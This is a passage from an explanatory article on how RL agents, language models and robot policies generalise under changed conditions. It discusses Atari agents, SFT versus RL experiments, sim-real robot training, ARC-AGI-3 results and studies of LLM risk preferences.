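DeepMind's Agent57, introduced in 2020, was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It descends from DQN and learns a range of policies, from very exploratory ones to ones that only pursue the score. DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible futures before each move. Both agents learn each game separately, and their published scores come from the game they trained on. Blüml and colleagues point out that researchers rarely check whether agents with such scores can cope with new situations.

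An agent that plays better can lose just as much performance as one that plays worse, as happened with PPO and DQN in Breakout with a red paddle and ball. Newer algorithms can also fail, and i-DQN, published in 2025, was one of the agents that couldn't get past the stationary cars in Freeway.

Blüml and colleagues did not test Agent57, or MuZero and Dreamer, which both plan with a learned model. Planning might help in an unfamiliar position, because the agent can work out where each move leads. But if the ball speeds up, a model learned from the ordinary game will still predict the old speed until the agent gets more training. Recent sample-efficient agents learn a game from a few hours of play, so they could train on the altered version with little extra play. They have also seen fewer positions, which might make them more brittle before that training.

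The finding about risk applies more directly, because Agent57 and MuZero both learn estimates of expected return, although compressing large values distorts those estimates.

### A language model with new rules

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, then adapt it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning, or both. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from a reward. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods under distributional shift, using a version of Meta's Llama model that accepts pictures as well as text.

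One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Another test changed the suits from black to red. In the second task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Another test moved it from New York to other cities around the world.

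Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some supervised fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives results under the changed conditions, as the percentage of correct steps in the two rows for new direction words and the percentage of completed tasks in the other rows.

| Change after training | Input | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
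|---|---|---|---|---|
| New values for face cards | Text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New values for face cards | Pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New direction words | Text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New direction words | Pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red suits | Pictures | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | Pictures | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

In all six tests, reinforcement learning improved the model and supervised fine-tuning made it worse. When the text used new direction words, supervised fine-tuning made the model lose a skill it had at the start. These results are strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces brittle policies.

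The title still overstates how well reinforcement learning generalizes. "Generalizes" here means only that training under one rule also raised the score under another, even if the model did worse under the second. In the card game with new values, the model still failed about 85% of the time. Even with 91.8% of steps correct, only about 42% of ten-step routes would be free of mistakes, if the mistakes were independent.

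The test also gave the model help that an Atari agent doesn't get. The prompt stated the current rule, so the model could read that a king was now worth 13. DQN got no such notice when its paddle was moved. A program also checked each answer and let the model try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one check, reinforcement learning raised the card-game score under the new rule by 0.48 percentage points. With ten checks, the gain was 5.99 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recovering after a mistake, as in the picture-guessing task, where ruling out wrong answers worked better than repeating them.

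The success of reinforcement learning also depended on how much supervised fine-tuning came before it. Without any, every run on the text version of the card game failed, because the model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no useful reward. After too much, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rule. In the picture version of the card game, supervised fine-tuning did poorly even under the training rule, so its low scores there are only partly a failure to generalise.

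Later work questions whether the learning method explains the contrast. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning tends to generalise better, but tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. It also cites a finding that training relatively small models to copy another model's answers can improve their reasoning more than reinforcement learning does. Chu and colleagues' result may therefore depend partly on the examples they used for supervised fine-tuning.

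### What pretraining may add

Broad pretraining could supply the variety that DQN's training lacked. In the simplified Pong example, the weight on a background spot kept its random starting value because the spot never changed in training. A model pretrained on varied text and pictures should have far fewer untrained weights. The pretraining data for the Llama model that Chu and colleagues later trained probably included red playing cards, foreign cities and the phrase "turn left". Reinforcement learning on black cards then only had to improve a skill that already worked for both colours.

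This explanation raises the same objection as the varied training in Procgen. Red cards differ from what the model saw during reinforcement learning, but it probably saw them in pretraining. A red ball is entirely new to a DQN agent trained on ordinary Breakout. This difference matters when predicting how the model will handle a change that was also absent from its pretraining.

Chu and colleagues' experiment can't test the explanation, because every run started from the same pretrained model. The natural control would be a network with random parameters, but it might never write a valid equation and so never earn a reward. Pretraining alone isn't enough, since as of March 2026, language models that answered without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule.

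### Robots with new objects

A related experiment used real robot arms. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, started from two pretrained policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first trained each policy to copy real and simulated demonstrations, then let it practise in simulation with the loss

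total loss = reinforcement learning loss + β · (error in copying real demonstrations)

The second term preserves the policy's ability to act on real camera images, and β sets its weight. The table gives average success rates in percent on four real tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer.

| Policy | Copying real demonstrations | Copying real and simulated demonstrations | With reinforcement learning |
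|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1 | 40.0 | 64.0 |
| π0.5 | 26.7 | 45.9 | 66.1 |

To test distributional shift, the researchers had π0.5 pick up objects of unfamiliar kinds and start from arm positions outside the training range. The policy that copied only real demonstrations got much worse in both tests. Simulated demonstrations helped, and the policy trained with reinforcement learning had the highest success rate and the smallest drop.

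They also tested whether more varied images could produce the same benefit. On the ordinary pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded 81.3% of the time with reinforcement learning and 67.2% when it learned to imitate real demonstrations and visually altered versions of them. A policy trained in simulation with many table and background textures succeeded 10.9% of the time. That last comparison is uneven because the policy had no real demonstrations to learn from. Without them, the reinforcement learning method succeeded only 6.3% of the time.

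The results suggest that practice in simulation can make a pretrained policy less brittle, but the experiment was small. Shi and colleagues tested one trained policy per condition, with 64 pick-and-place attempts each. The policy trained with reinforcement learning also had far more experience than the others, so some of its advantage may come from the extra practice rather than from learning by reward. Like Chu and colleagues, they did not include a policy without pretraining for comparison.

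### Unfamiliar games

The most dramatic recent progress is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how few actions it needs.

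When the benchmark came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1%. The best score, as corrected in April, was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it saves.

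Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. OpenAI had already described the effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but an earlier OpenAI model solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Much of the models' apparent inability to handle new games therefore came from losing information about what had happened in them.

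By November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores between 97% and 100% for four newer models: GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 (Carbon and Argon). The leaderboard doesn't show which harness produced each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the result from the second harness, so the new scores shouldn't be compared with 62.7%. However, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, although it scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

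Astra's notes suggest that it copes by keeping track of the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its unfinished plans, which it wrote down in a compact shorthand of its own. Schema Networks similarly handled a raised paddle in Breakout by learning rules of cause and effect. With the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it wasn't simply trying everything.

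ARC-AGI-3 shares one important feature with zero-shot evaluation on an altered Atari game: the model meets conditions it has not trained on, and its parameters stay fixed. But it differs in at least three ways:

- Astra can learn within a game by keeping notes and reasoning about them, whereas DQN sees only the last four pictures.
- The model has no well-practised policy for an earlier version of the game. An agent in altered Breakout has to stop doing what worked before, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can do this.
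- There is no score on an original version, so nobody can calculate a generalisation gap.

A model that does well on new games would probably also detect a raised paddle in Breakout if it had enough time to reason. This is only a prediction, and DQN has just a fifteenth of a second per decision in Breakout. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

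Some of the progress may also come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, the article reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined its rules in a more unusual way.

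That is the closest result here to brittleness in a general model. Stating a puzzle's rules before seeing evidence for them works well if the puzzle is of a familiar type, and fails if someone has changed it. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this kind of puzzle, but the tests can't show what data Anthropic used. They were also run on Opus 5, not on Astra or later models.

### How language models choose between gambles

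A language model can be insensitive to risk in its training objective or in the choices it makes when a prompt describes a gamble. These can differ because the money in the prompt is not the model's reward. Chu and colleagues' version of PPO maximises the expected sum of rewards, so, like A3C, it is risk-neutral about those rewards. But if human raters prefer cautious advice, a model that maximises its average rating will recommend the sure option, even though its training objective ignores risk.

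*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) measured the second kind of risk attitude by having nine models choose between gambles and sure amounts. When both had the same expected value, eight of the models took the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time, and the ninth, GPT-4o mini, took it 57% of the time. The eight models' choices are consistent with risk aversion but also with risk neutrality, because a risk-neutral agent may choose either option when the expected values are equal. Choices in which the gamble is worth more on average are better evidence, because refusing the gamble then lowers the expected payoff.

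The study also fitted the models' choices to prospect theory, a description of how people choose under risk. In a simple version, a gain of x has the value x^α and a loss of x has the value

−λ · x^α

where α describes how quickly larger amounts lose their effect and λ measures loss aversion. With λ at 1, losses and gains of the same size count equally. The usual estimate for people is about 2.25, so if α is 1, a person needs a possible gain of $22.50 to accept an equal chance of losing $10. Prospect theory described eight of the nine models best, but their estimates of λ ranged only from 0.88 to 1.59. The models showed a preference for sure amounts without much of the human dislike of losses.

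Other studies differ on how well theories of human choice describe the models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory captured the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) stresses the wording of the choice, comparing scenarios in ordinary language with the same decisions in purely mathematical form. It suggests that models may learn human responses to context along with the language. If so, a model has no single degree of risk aversion that holds across prompts.

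Training after pretraining does seem to affect these choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared pretrained models, models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and models that had also undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects human preferences between answers. The instruction-tuned models behaved consistently with standard utility formulas, while the other two groups did not fit any formula the study considered. The poor fit shows that reinforcement learning changed the pattern of choices, but not whether it made the models more or less cautious. It also doesn't show how a model would act if the gamble affected its own task, for example if it could risk losing all its work for a small chance of finishing sooner.
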